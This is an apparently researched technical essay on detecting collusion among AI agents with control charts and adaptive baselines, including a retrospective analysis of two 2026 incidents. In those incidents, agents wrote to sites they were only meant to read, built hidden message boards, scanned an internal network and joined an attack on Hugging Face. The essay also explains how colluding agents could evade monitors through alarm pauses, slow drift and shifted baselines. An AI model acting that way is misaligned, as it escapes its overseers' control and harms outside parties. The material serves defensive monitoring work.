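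A simple model for this is a first-order autoregression, in which each count's deviation from the mean is a fraction ρ of the previous deviation plus new random variation. Averaging then removes less of the variation, because neighboring counts tend to be too high or too low together. The variance of the EWMA is larger than for independent counts by a factor of

(1 + ρ(1 − λ)) / (1 − ρ(1 − λ))

With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, this is 1.45/0.55, or about 2.6, so a limit of L = 2.7 works like one of 1.66. The table compares these cases for a baseline of 20 messages an hour, with approximate times between false alarms.

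| Hourly counts | Effective L with Poisson limits | Average time between false alarms | Upper limit that restores L = 2.7 | Hour in which the expected EWMA crosses it after a rise to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson and independent | 2.70 | 370 hours | 22.8 | 8th |
| Four times the Poisson variance | 1.35 | 20 hours | 25.5 | never |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.66 | 40 hours | 24.5 | 22nd |
| Both | 0.83 | 10 hours | 29.0 | never |

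When both problems are present, the corrected chart is of little use against colluders who send five extra messages an hour. The expected EWMA would reach the limit only if they sent more than nine extra messages an hour.

Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, describe the usual way to handle correlated counts. The operator fits a model that forecasts each count from earlier ones and charts the forecast errors, which are nearly independent if the model is right. But the counts used for forecasting soon include the colluders' messages. With ρ = 0.5, a lasting rise of five messages gives an average forecast error of five in the first hour but only 2.5 in every later hour. That is 0.65 standard deviations of the forecast error, which an EWMA chart would take about 20 hours to detect. This is hardly better than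 widening the limits, because correlated counts contain less evidence of a change than independent ones.

Louw and colleagues warn that their basic chart, which compares each observation with limits around the latest EWMA, also gives too many false alarms when its forecasting model fits poorly. Their improved version pauses after each alarm, ignoring further signals for a set number of observations. One change then triggers one alarm instead of a long series, but a second change goes unnoticed until the pause ends. Colluders who knew about the pause could wait for an alarm with an innocent cause, or trigger an alarm themselves, and plan while it lasts.

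*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a CUSUM chart to catch agents that are about to fail a task. Its method learns what healthy runs look like, scores how surprising each new measurement is, and accumulates the scores in the chart. The method could also score message counts, but the operator would need runs known to be free of collusion for it to learn from.

Failed requests also make counts uneven. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents on Moltbook were due to check in every 20 minutes, or 504 times a week, but each had only about 400 sessions. The researchers restarted sessions by hand after errors and rate limits, sometimes at a different frequency. If an outage delays an hour's 20 messages until the next hour, the counts are 0 and 40. The EWMA goes from 20 to 18 and then to 20.2 without raising an alarm, but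 a Shewhart chart would give two false alarms.

Retries can cause a false alarm if the log records every attempt. When each message fails twice before it gets through, the count triples from 20 to 60 and the EWMA crosses its limit within an hour. Counting only delivered messages prevents this. But it also discards repeated attempts to use a blocked channel, which the operator would want to know about, so failed attempts should be counted separately.

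### Updates and outages

A new model, prompt or set of rules can change the mean permanently. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced shifts in the activity of Moltbook agents to changes in the instructions the agents download, using archived copies. When the site redesigned its check-in instructions around 1 March, daily posts fell by about half. Rate limits and content filters had an immediate effect, but general advice, such as "upvote good posts", had none until it became an explicit step in the agents' checklist. An operator might therefore be able to predict which updates will change the baseline.

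A change in how agents work together can have a large effect on traffic. In Lamagna and colleagues' experiment, which used the same model and task throughout, teams sent 30 requests per run when every agent wrote to every other agent, compared with 14 when agents took turns. The teams that wrote to everyone also finished sooner, so they sent more than six times as many requests per second during discussions.

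If the operator keeps the old baseline after an update that doubles traffic, the chart gives an alarm almost immediately. An update that halves traffic is more dangerous if the chart has no lower limit. If the mean falls from 20 to 10 messages an hour, colluders can add ten an hour without raising the count above its old mean.

An operator can restart the chart with a new baseline after every known update, but collecting the baseline takes time. If each baseline needs 80 hours of counts, an operator who changed the prompts every week would spend nearly half of each week collecting baseline data, and any collusion that began with the update would become part of the baseline. Updating only some of the agents at first would let the operator keep monitoring the others. The operator could also re-estimate the baseline continually, but that would give colluders a different opportunity.

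The chart also needs to be restarted after an outage. Moltbook's operators took the site offline for about 44 hours after a security breach. In the example, 44 hours without messages would lower the EWMA to 0.2. If agents began to collude as soon as the channel reopened and raised the mean to 25, the expected EWMA would take 23 hours to cross the upper limit. Resetting the EWMA to 20 would cut this to the usual eight hours, but only if the underlying traffic returns to normal.

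Traffic on Moltbook did not return to normal at first. Every agent's owner had to set up new credentials for it. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. An operator should probably wait until the usual agents are back before relying on the old baseline, although this leaves a gap in monitoring.

### Methods that assume less

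An operator who does not trust a formula can set the limits by running the chart on records of normal traffic. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) calibrates EWMA, CUSUM and three other detectors this way for conversations with language models. For each detector, the researchers choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of unchanged conversations that trigger an alarm below a set level. Records of normal traffic already include bursts and correlation, so the operator does not have to model them.

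Setting the limits from observed traffic requires long records. If false alarms should come every 370 hours on average, observing ten of them takes about 3,700 hours, or five months, and the agents will probably have changed by then. An operator can simulate as many hours as needed from a fitted model, but the limits are only as good as the model. Resampling whole days from a shorter record is a reasonable compromise. It preserves the bursts and the daily cycle, although it loses any correlation from one day to the next.

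E-detectors guarantee a minimum ARL without a model of how the counts vary. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains them as a game in which a gambler bets that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they had not. If the gambler becomes rich, the data have probably changed.

A simple version for message counts gives the gambler one new unit of money every hour. The gambler stakes everything, and the bet multiplies the total by the count divided by 20:

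Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × xₜ/20

While the mean is 20, the multiplier averages 1, so the bets gain nothing on average and the expected total after t hours is the t units the gambler has received. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 370, the average time to a false alarm is at least 370 hours. This holds for both Poisson and bursty counts, as long as the expected next count is never above 20, whatever the earlier counts were.

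If the mean rises to 25 and the counts are Poisson, the total typically grows by about 22% an hour. The first-order formula gives a delay of 29 hours for the e-detector, compared with 10 for a CUSUM chart that assumes Poisson counts. Both figures are probably too high, but the e-detector is clearly slower. A better betting rule would reduce the difference.

Zhou and colleagues' method compares each observation with the average of a calibration set, so it does not require the true mean. It also lets the gambler change the bet as evidence accumulates. The guarantee holds only approximately for small calibration sets, but 30 observations were enough in their experiments, which used text and images rather than message counts. The theory also requires the observations to be independent and to have the same distribution until the real change.

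Correlated traffic violates this condition because one busy hour makes another more likely, so the gambler can profit without any collusion. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), which studies models that keep adjusting to incoming data, shows how badly an e-detector can fail when its assumptions do not hold. The researchers replayed 405 recorded streams that contained no real shift, and both of their e-detectors gave an alarm in every one, even at a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, one detector gave a median of 320 alarms per run in 135 of these runs.

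An e-detector therefore handles an unknown amount of overdispersion well. The operator still needs a regression baseline and a restart after an update, and has to deal with correlation first.

### Agents that live for minutes

Many agents stop before an hourly chart records its first count. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the median user-started task was active for 21 seconds and the median automatic task for 8 seconds. Moltbook agents lasted longer, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions had stopped at least two days before the end of a 40-day study. A chart of the whole system can continue after individual agents stop, but a chart of one agent or team often has to give its alarm within a few intervals.

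Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested two sequential monitors on recorded streams of four or eight agent tasks. The monitors counted tasks in which the agent violated a security goal, not messages. Each had a nominal false alarm probability of 5% per stream. The first monitor checked for a violation rate of 50% against a normal rate of 5%, and the second allowed for many possible rates. The table gives the results for two sets of streams in which something was wrong.

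| Streams | Monitor | Ended before any alarm | Average delay when there was an alarm | Violations prevented per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 streams of 4 tasks | Single rate | 17 (35%) | 2.68 tasks | 0.44 of 2.00 |
| 48 streams of 4 tasks | Many rates | 23 (48%) | 2.36 tasks | 0.44 of 2.00 |
| 50 streams of 8 tasks | Single rate | 33 (66%) | 6.00 tasks | 0.18 of 1.72 |
| 50 streams of 8 tasks | Many rates | 36 (72%) | 6.64 tasks | 0.14 of 1.72 |

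In two further sets of 50 eight-task streams, 41 and 28 streams ended before each monitor gave an alarm. The average delays leave out these streams, so they make the monitors look faster than they were. Neither monitor gave a false alarm in 48 clean four-task streams, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 6%.

The streams were missed partly because the first monitor can never give an alarm before the second violation. It needs evidence of 20 to 1, and one violation provides only 10 to 1, since a violation is ten times as probable at a rate of 50% as at 5%. Singh concludes that short deployments need access restrictions and checks while the agents run, in addition to statistical monitoring.

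In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) offer a way to set limits for runs whose length is unknown in advance. They developed it to stop agents that were going to give a wrong answer, but it works for any statistic, including an EWMA of message counts. The operator applies the chart to a set of normal runs, records the highest value in each, and sets the limit near the top of these values. This controls the probability of a false alarm over a whole run.

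The method requires at least 59 normal runs for calibration to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future runs will have a false alarm. With exactly 59, the limit is the highest value among them. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises the minimum to 299 runs. Limits this high may leave little chance of detecting a modest rise in a run of only a few intervals. Future runs must also resemble the calibration runs, so a new prompt or a different kind of task requires a new set of calibration runs.

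The remaining option is to plot the total messages from each finished job as one point on a chart that continues from job to job. If jobs normally average 20 messages and collusion raises this to 25 in every job, the EWMA needs about eight jobs to detect the change, which could take less than an hour when jobs last minutes. This would suit a fault that a new model introduces in every team. But a group that colludes in a single job adds only one high count, which the operator gets after the job is over.

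## Baselines that adapt, and the slow changes they absorb

Suppose the agents on a channel that averages 20 messages an hour learn that asking a colleague is quicker than searching the files, and the average rises to 22. The change is harmless, but an EWMA chart with its baseline fixed at 20 would give a false alarm roughly every day and a half, because its upper limit is still 22.8. The operator could use an adaptive baseline, such as the average of the last 168 hourly counts. After a week the baseline would be about 22, and false alarms would return to about one per 370 hours. But the chart would adjust in the same way if colluders were sending the two extra messages an hour.

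The same choice arises when monitoring computer networks for intruders. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a draft from the US standards agency, distinguishes static profiles of normal activity, which go out of date, from dynamic profiles, which adjust constantly. It warns that software with a dynamic profile may come to treat malicious activity as normal if it grows slowly enough. A fixed baseline can also include malicious activity, since intruders may already be active while the software builds its first profile.

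### A simulation with agents that learn

Helm and colleagues tried both kinds of baseline on a simulated group of agents. Their chart used a Shewhart-type rule and tracked a summary of the agents' answers rather than message counts. Its alarm rates therefore do not carry over to an EWMA chart of message counts, but their main argument does.

The group had five agents, each made up of a language model (the older GPT-4o mini) and a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about today's weather. Each agent started with the answers to a different fifth of the questions. At every step, each agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and stored any useful replies. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is no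 better than chance. To do their job, the agents had to keep learning, so their behavior never settled down.

To monitor the group, Helm and colleagues compared all the agents' answers at each step with their answers at other steps, and reduced the differences to one number per step. The chart gave an alarm when this number was too many standard deviations from the average of a reference window. The fixed baseline used steps 100 to 300 as its window, while the adaptive baseline used the latest 200 steps.

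The chart gave repeated false alarms with the fixed baseline because ordinary learning steadily moved the group away from its early behavior. With the adaptive baseline, the values mostly stayed within the limits.

Helm and colleagues then corrupted one of the five agents so that it answered many questions with a planted phrase. When the agent changed quickly, the adaptive chart gave several alarms in a row. When it changed slowly, the chart's limits moved with the values and the chart largely missed the change, although the agent ended up giving the planted phrase just as often. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the quick change and then partly recovered. After the slow change, it declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the quick one.

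The pattern held when they repeated each case 100 times, using a simple program in place of the language model to save money. The slow change triggered fewer alarms than the fast one whether the limits were two, three or five standard deviations wide, and at five it was nearly indistinguishable from no attack.

The simulations also included groups of up to 100,000 agents. In one of the largest, 100 bad agents got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart gave no more alarms than in matching runs without bad agents. Slow change was sometimes visible, though. With a smaller pool of questions, a single bad agent reached every other agent, and in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80%. This increase is measurable across many runs, but an operator watching one system would find it hard to notice.

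The experiments tested the bad agent only against the adaptive chart, so the claim that a fixed baseline would detect slow change rests on reasoning alone. If a chart already gave repeated false alarms, an operator would learn little from the few more that a bad agent added. Helm and colleagues also calculated the charted number from all the steps at once, including later ones, so they have not yet shown how the method performs live.

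### Why a lasting change disappears

Let x be the newest value on the chart, and let m and σ be the average and standard deviation of the values in the window. The chart gives an alarm when (x − m)/σ is too far from zero. If a lasting change has added the same amount, δ, to the newest value and to every value in the window, then m has also risen by δ, and

((x + δ) − (m + δ))/σ = (x − m)/σ

Once the baseline window lies wholly after a lasting shift, the shift cancels out and the alarm rate returns to its in-control value. A chart with a 200-step window therefore has 200 steps in which to detect the shift. Capizzi and Zago (2022), in *Implementation of self-starting monitoring schemes based on online parameter learning*, call this period a "window of opportunity". They discuss charts that update their own baselines, including an EWMA chart for Poisson counts, and note that small shifts are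 especially likely to still be undetected when the period ends.

For message counts the cancellation is not exact, because a Poisson count varies more when its mean is higher. Helm and colleagues caution that the alarm rate may then settle at a different value. The difference should be small if the operator re-estimates the standard deviation as well as the mean. If the mean rose from 20 to 25 messages an hour, the limits would widen from 2.77 to 3.10 messages either side of the baseline, and the chart would again give roughly one false alarm per 370 hours.

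A chart with memory has the same weakness, because the problem comes from the baseline, whichever statistic the operator compares with it. An EWMA chart with an adaptive baseline compares an average of roughly the last day with an average over a longer window, and after a lasting change both settle at the new level. If a CUSUM chart's reference value depends on an adaptive baseline, the reference value catches up with the counts and the cumulative total stops growing. The CUSUM still has an advantage over a Shewhart chart, because it keeps the excess it added up while the change was entering the window. But when a change is slow enough, there is almost no excess to add at any step.

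The length of the window determines how long a sudden change stays visible. The table shows when the expected EWMA is above the upper limit after a jump from 20 to 25 messages an hour, with λ = 0.1 and L = 2.7. The calculation ignores random error in the baseline.

| Baseline | Hours after the jump in which the expected EWMA is above the limit |
|---|---|
| Last 24 hours | never |
| Last 72 hours | 12th to 27th |
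| Last 168 hours (one week) | 9th to 71st |
| Last 672 hours (four weeks) | 8th to 281st |
| Fixed | 8th onwards |

With a one-day window, the baseline follows the EWMA so closely that the difference between them never reaches the limit. Systems for detecting disease outbreaks often reduce this problem with a guard band, a gap between the baseline window and the count under test. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes an EWMA chart with a 50-day baseline and a ten-day guard band. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for two common charts with seven-count baselines, one of which skips the two most recent counts. In the example, adding a one-day guard band to the one-day window would keep the expected EWMA above the limit from the 8th hour to the 34th.

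A guard band delays a change's effect on the baseline but does not prevent it. This delay is enough to detect a sudden jump, which needs to be visible for only a few hours. But a gradual change enters the EWMA and the baseline at almost the same time, so the difference between them can stay small even as traffic rises substantially.

### The trade-off

Helm and colleagues conclude that monitors with fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while monitors with adaptive baselines miss slow adversaries. They prove that, under certain conditions and with enough bad agents, some gradual change can shift the group by a given amount, up to a ceiling, while barely raising the alarm rate. The proof assumes that normal values are independent and always come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge was not true even in their own simulation. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that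 no monitoring procedure can both tolerate legitimate change and detect every adversary.

The conjecture is hard to dispute for a chart that uses only message counts. Suppose honest agents could plausibly double their traffic as they take on more joint work, and colluders' extra messages raise the total along the same path. The two series of counts are then identical, so any rule based on them will raise an alarm equally often in both cases. The operator can distinguish the cases only with other information, such as a record of updates, the list of assigned tasks or the text of the messages. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain even for monitors with access to tool calls or a model's internal activations, but they describe this as an open question.

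A fixed baseline can also cause too many false alarms when nothing drifts, because the operator has to estimate it from limited data. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated EWMA charts with λ = 0.1 designed for an in-control ARL of 370. When they estimated a fixed baseline from 200 samples of five measurements, the ARL averaged only 248 across charts, and a tenth of the charts had an ARL of 96 or less. Adding 1,800 more clean samples to the baseline during monitoring raised the average to 345. Their baseline kept all the accepted data instead of discarding the oldest, so it would follow a change more slowly than a moving window.

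### Controlling what enters the baseline

One set of the same simulations tested the effect of bad data in the baseline. The process had a 10% chance of a large shift at each sample, and the shift lasted until the chart gave an alarm. If the user discarded only the sample that triggered the alarm, the EWMA chart's in-control ARL fell to 44, or to 23 when the first baseline came from only five samples. The EWMA chart often needed more than one sample to detect the shift, and by then the earlier bad samples were already in the baseline. A Shewhart chart, which detected these large shifts almost immediately, kept an ARL of about 370. The EWMA chart's ARL also stayed high, at about 342, when the user found the cause of each alarm and removed all the bad data back to the start of the shift.

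After a confirmed case of collusion, an operator should therefore remove from the baseline every hour since the collusion began, not just the hour of the alarm. Finding the start may require reading old messages. The operator also needs an alarm to prompt the removal, so this method offers no protection against a change that the chart has absorbed without one.

A more cautious approach is to delay updates, so that suspicious data have time to trigger an alarm before they enter the baseline. *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2020) tested this on Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts and found that it significantly improved detection. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes a rule that stops updating while the chart looks suspicious and resumes afterwards. It reports much better detection of small shifts and of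 shifts early in monitoring, with little loss for large or late ones. Both papers study industrial-style processes, not agents. The rule should help detect modest but sudden collusion. It would probably help less with slow change, which may never make the chart look suspicious enough to stop updating.

### Changing the baseline only for a known reason

Another option is to keep the baseline fixed between updates to the agents, and to set a new one only after someone has checked the update and its effect on traffic. Medical laboratories have tested changing baselines after known events. *The Effect of Uncertainty Components Such as Recalibration* (Winkel and Zhang, 2005) found that recalibrating an instrument or starting a new batch of a chemical could change the average measurement, and that there were too many false alarms without a new control chart after each such event.

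DISA, the agency that runs the US military's networks, has a similar rule for network security products that detect unusual traffic. Its *Network Infrastructure Policy Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024), as reproduced by the compliance site ATO Pathways, requires operators to rebuild a product's baseline when mission requirements change or when they expect traffic patterns to change significantly. The requirement shows that the procedure is practical enough for an organization to mandate, but it is not evidence that the procedure catches slow intruders.

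Advice for factories is stricter about unexplained changes. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, lists four questions that Perry Regier of Dow Chemical used before revising control limits: whether the process behaves differently from before, whether the reason is known, whether the new behavior is desirable, and whether it should continue. The limits should change only if all four answers are yes. NIST's handbook on measurement likewise advises looking for drift and repairing its cause first, and resetting the limits only if the process cannot return to its old state. An adaptive baseline has no such checks, so it adjusts to a new level of traffic whether or not anyone knows the reason.

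For agents, the second question will often be the hardest. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, nobody updated the agents, and their behavior drifted because they learned from one another. An operator who changed the baseline only after updates would still get false alarms between updates, as with a fixed baseline. The rule works best where agents keep little memory from job to job, because most lasting changes in traffic then come from something the operator did.

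### Keeping an old reference

An operator can also run an adaptive chart for hourly alarms and keep a frozen baseline alongside it. Once a month, say, a reviewer compares the current baseline with the frozen one and tries to explain any difference. If messages per agent have risen by a quarter since January, the reviewer can check whether new tasks or new instructions account for the rise. The comparison makes accumulated drift visible, though it cannot show whether colluders caused it. One unexplained difference a month is also much easier to investigate than a false alarm every day or two.

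Nobody appears to have tested how adaptive baselines absorb slow changes in message traffic between agents. The closest evidence comes from medical AI, where a regulator wants to keep a program's accuracy from slipping as its manufacturer repeatedly updates it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated updates that each made the program slightly worse overall. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, the small losses accumulated, and the final version was significantly worse than the first at both recognizing disease and ruling it out. Rules that compared each update with every previously approved version limited the decline.

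Comparing only with the first version also worked badly. In a second simulation, where the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered, that rule performed much like approving everything. A single frozen reference for message counts has a similar weakness, because after an update that reduces normal traffic, colluders could add messages without exceeding the old level. The operator should therefore keep every approved baseline and the reason for each change, and compare new traffic with both the most recent baselines and the oldest.

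The operator could also limit how far the baseline may drift before a person has to approve the change, though this too is only a proposal for agent traffic. The limit should apply to the total movement since the last approval, because a limit on each automatic update would let many small updates add up, as they did in Feng and colleagues' first simulation.

Suppose a weekly baseline needs approval if it moves more than two messages an hour from an approved baseline of 20. If the hourly counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the weekly average has a standard error of 0.35 messages, so random variation would almost never trigger a review. With four times the Poisson variance and a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring hours, the standard error is about 1.2, and random variation would trigger a review about every ten weeks. That seems an acceptable amount of work. But a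 permitted rise of two messages an hour is still 336 messages a week, which could be plenty for a small group of colluders. The limit caps how much traffic the baseline can absorb without review, and reviewers have to decide what to do about larger changes. They could approve a harmful change by mistake, especially if they get used to approving harmless ones.

### Using several windows

An operator might run several charts at once, with baselines of, say, a day, a week and a month. The shorter windows adapt quickly after legitimate changes, while the longer ones keep a lasting change visible for longer. There is little evidence for this combination, because the available studies mostly vary the window to find a suitable length. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* describes charts of disease counts with baselines of two, four and eight weeks. *Evaluating and implementing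 temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that lengthening a seven-day baseline to 14 or 28 days hardly changed the forecast error on New York City health data. Neither result shows whether several windows together would catch a slow change that a single window would miss.

Helm and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a related combination of an adaptive Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart that also takes its reference from recent data. A change that triggers no alarm on one chart might trigger one on the other, so an adversary may have fewer ways to avoid detection. As with any extra charts, using the pair would require wider limits.

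Every baseline can still absorb a change that is slow compared with the longest window, however many windows there are. Lengthening that window helps, but it also makes its baseline slower to follow legitimate changes. A one-year window would behave much like a fixed baseline for most of that year and give many of the same false alarms.

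## What two incidents in 2026 show

Twice in 2026, agents run by OpenAI built unapproved message boards, one on a public German wiki and the other on OpenAI's internal software package service. No published account mentions a control chart on either board, but the records are detailed enough to estimate when a chart would have raised an alarm. The second incident also shows how people responded to other kinds of alarms.

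### The German wiki

The agents were working on timed research questions and were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They first wrote to the wiki on 24 May, and for about three weeks they mostly posted lists of links useful for their tasks. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a volunteer moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and started to delete them.

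Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the traffic from 14,591 archived edits and dated the start of coordination to 09:27 UTC on 16 June. Only 7 of the 1,305 edits that added text before then were about coordination, compared with more than 80% between 10:00 and 11:00 that morning. A statistical test that did not use Lütje's date also put the change before 09:30 that day, to within 15 minutes.

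The archive contains 2,603 edits from 16 June, 1,297 from 17 June and 6,543 from 18 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. collusion.wiki reports that network addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and infers that the company probably intervened. Willison quotes a Reuters report from early September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", so they may have learned of it after June. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents wrote to several internet sites.

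Most of the largest spike in edits came from a single runaway loop rather than coordination. The archive shows 2,350 edits in the busiest hour, on the evening of 18 June, and the loop made 1,769 of them by copying four lines onto 293 pages in 14 minutes. An operator who ranked the days by edits would have investigated the wrong day first. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) leaves out agents that never wrote on a page about a task, most of which were link posters active on 18 June.

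Even outside that spike, not every edit was a message. Murtuza classified 4,320 of 13,692 edits (31.6%) as communication between agents. Lütje also found that 59% of the agents' attempts to save a page left no archived version. The edit count is therefore a poor estimate of the message count, although a chart could still detect a large change in the edit count.

Murtuza's work also shows an advantage of counting edits, which requires no list of search words. A first search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33 edits that looked like communication. The total rose to 4,320 after Murtuza read samples of the edits and added the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort". An operator who relied on the first list would have missed more than 99% of these messages.

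Charts of individual senders would have been of little use. The edits came from 14,277 network addresses, almost one for each edit. The agents used 3,103 names, and 43% of those names appeared on only one edit. Lütje estimates about 876 separate runs of the task. An operator could have counted edits for the whole wiki or for each page, but could not have built a reliable history for each agent.

Looking for pairs of agents is also easy to get wrong. Murtuza first tested whether edits made to the same page at around the same time came from different agents more often than expected by chance. The result looked highly significant, but the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved two different agents, so the test could not have given any other answer. After Murtuza corrected the error, edits close together in time came from the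 same agent more often than expected. An agent that keeps editing a page can produce the same burst in a count as a conversation between agents.

### A retrospective chart of the wiki

The following calculation uses the settings from the earlier examples (λ = 0.1 and L = 2.7) and counts that researchers assembled after the incident.

The wiki had about 20 edits in the previous decade, an average of 0.0055 a day. If the operator had used this as the baseline for an EWMA chart of daily edits, the upper limit would have been 0.051. A single edit raises the moving average to 0.105, so every edit would trigger an alarm, and the chart would be equivalent to the simpler rule of checking every edit. That rule would have given an alarm on 24 May, and about two false alarms a year from ordinary visitors.

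If the operator had instead started monitoring on 24 May and used the first 23 days as the baseline, the 1,305 edits in those days would have given a mean of about 57 a day. The count of 2,603 on 16 June would then have raised the EWMA from 57 to 311, far above the Poisson limit of 61.

The actual traffic was probably much burstier than a Poisson process, but that could not have prevented the alarm. Even if all 1,305 edits had come on one day, the most variable case possible, the standard deviation of the daily counts would have been 272 and the upper limit 225, still below 311. The count of 1,305 excludes saves that added no text, so the true baseline may have been somewhat higher.

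An hourly chart would have raised the alarm sooner, probably within a few hours of the start of coordination. With a baseline of 2.35 edits an hour and Poisson limits, 12 edits in one hour would trigger an alarm. Even if the variance were 100 times the Poisson value, about 100 edits in an hour would trigger one, and edits averaged 108 an hour across all of 16 June.

| What the operator charts | Baseline | First alarm | Compared with the start of coordination |
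|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit | 20 edits in ten years | 24 May, 06:02 UTC | 23 days before |
| EWMA of daily edits | The agents' first 23 days | End of 16 June | 14.5 hours after |
| EWMA of hourly edits | The agents' first 23 days | Probably during 16 June | Probably a few hours after |

The difference of more than three weeks comes from the baseline. By 16 June, 57 unauthorized edits a day would have counted as normal against a baseline calculated from recent data.

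The alarm on 24 May would have warned that agents could write to the wiki, but it would not have been evidence of collusion, because an agent might post a list of links for its own use as well as to help other agents. Investigators could still have closed the channel at that point, before the conversations began.

The result also depends on which events the operator counts. In the 54 days before the agents arrived, the wiki received 621,524 ordinary page requests, or about 480 an hour. If these followed a Poisson distribution, the EWMA limit would be about 14 requests above the baseline. The agents' 2.35 edits an hour would not have raised the expected average above that limit, although they were more than 10,000 times the wiki's normal editing rate. The agents also searched and read pages, and from 24 May to the end of July the wiki received more than five times as many requests per day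 as before. A chart of all requests would therefore probably have given an alarm at some point, but the alarm would have been a less direct sign that agents were writing to each other.

A chart of edits to one wiki misses messages sent elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki between May and July, and exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further sites after the first report. OpenAI could not have charted each site separately in advance, because it did not know which sites the agents would use. It could have counted all outgoing writes together, with an expected total of zero, but only if it could identify in its logs the writes made through tools meant for reading.

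### The package service

The second board was on Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents wrote their first file there on 20 April and their first note to another agent on 12 May, when one asked for a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. The activity continued for weeks, and late on 4 July its volume made the service unavailable.

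OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also cleared the board. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents started a new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of roughly 550 an hour. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

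The table shows what people at OpenAI noticed while this was happening.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access | The board remained in use |
| 27 June | A security tool gave an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
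| 5 July | Monitoring systems gave an alert after the outage | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool gave an alert about unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Responders began stopping the evaluations that day |

The alert on 19 July came six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

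None of these alerts came from a count of messages, although heavy traffic caused the outage on 4 July. A chart of total requests might have raised an alarm before the service failed, but OpenAI has not published the hourly counts needed to check. The alarm might also have gone to engineers who were thinking about server capacity rather than whether agents were communicating.

### Total requests or first writes

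Even a busy message board can be hard to detect in the total traffic of a service that thousands of agents use. Suppose the package service normally received 100,000 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 10,000. These figures are invented, but variation of 10% would not be unusual when evaluations start and stop. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.7, the upper limit is about 6,200 requests above the baseline. The new board's average of 550 messages an hour is less than a tenth of that, although the real increase in requests would have been larger because agents also made requests to read the board. The single note on 12 May would have been undetectable in the total.

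Agents needed the service only to download packages, so the expected number of files or folders they wrote was zero. An alarm triggered by any such write would have gone off on 20 April, 22 days before the first note. On 8 July, it would have gone off at 16:01 UTC. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so if responders had acted on the alarm immediately, they would have had about 60 hours to close the board before the breach.

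An EWMA chart of agents' writes could hardly have improved on this, since the first message was already a breach. With a baseline from late June, the chart might have performed much worse, because the baseline would have included the old board's traffic. A busy new board could then have looked like a return to normal after the outage.

A rule about first writes also has drawbacks. The package server normally stores copies of packages, so the operator would have to separate files written by agents from files the server created. Agents also write for reasons other than collusion. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began with an agent leaving a note as external memory or to test a system. The rule would raise an alarm for each such note, and OpenAI has not said how many there were. In a company that runs millions of agent tasks, even if agents rarely left such notes, the rule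 could produce more alarms than people can investigate.

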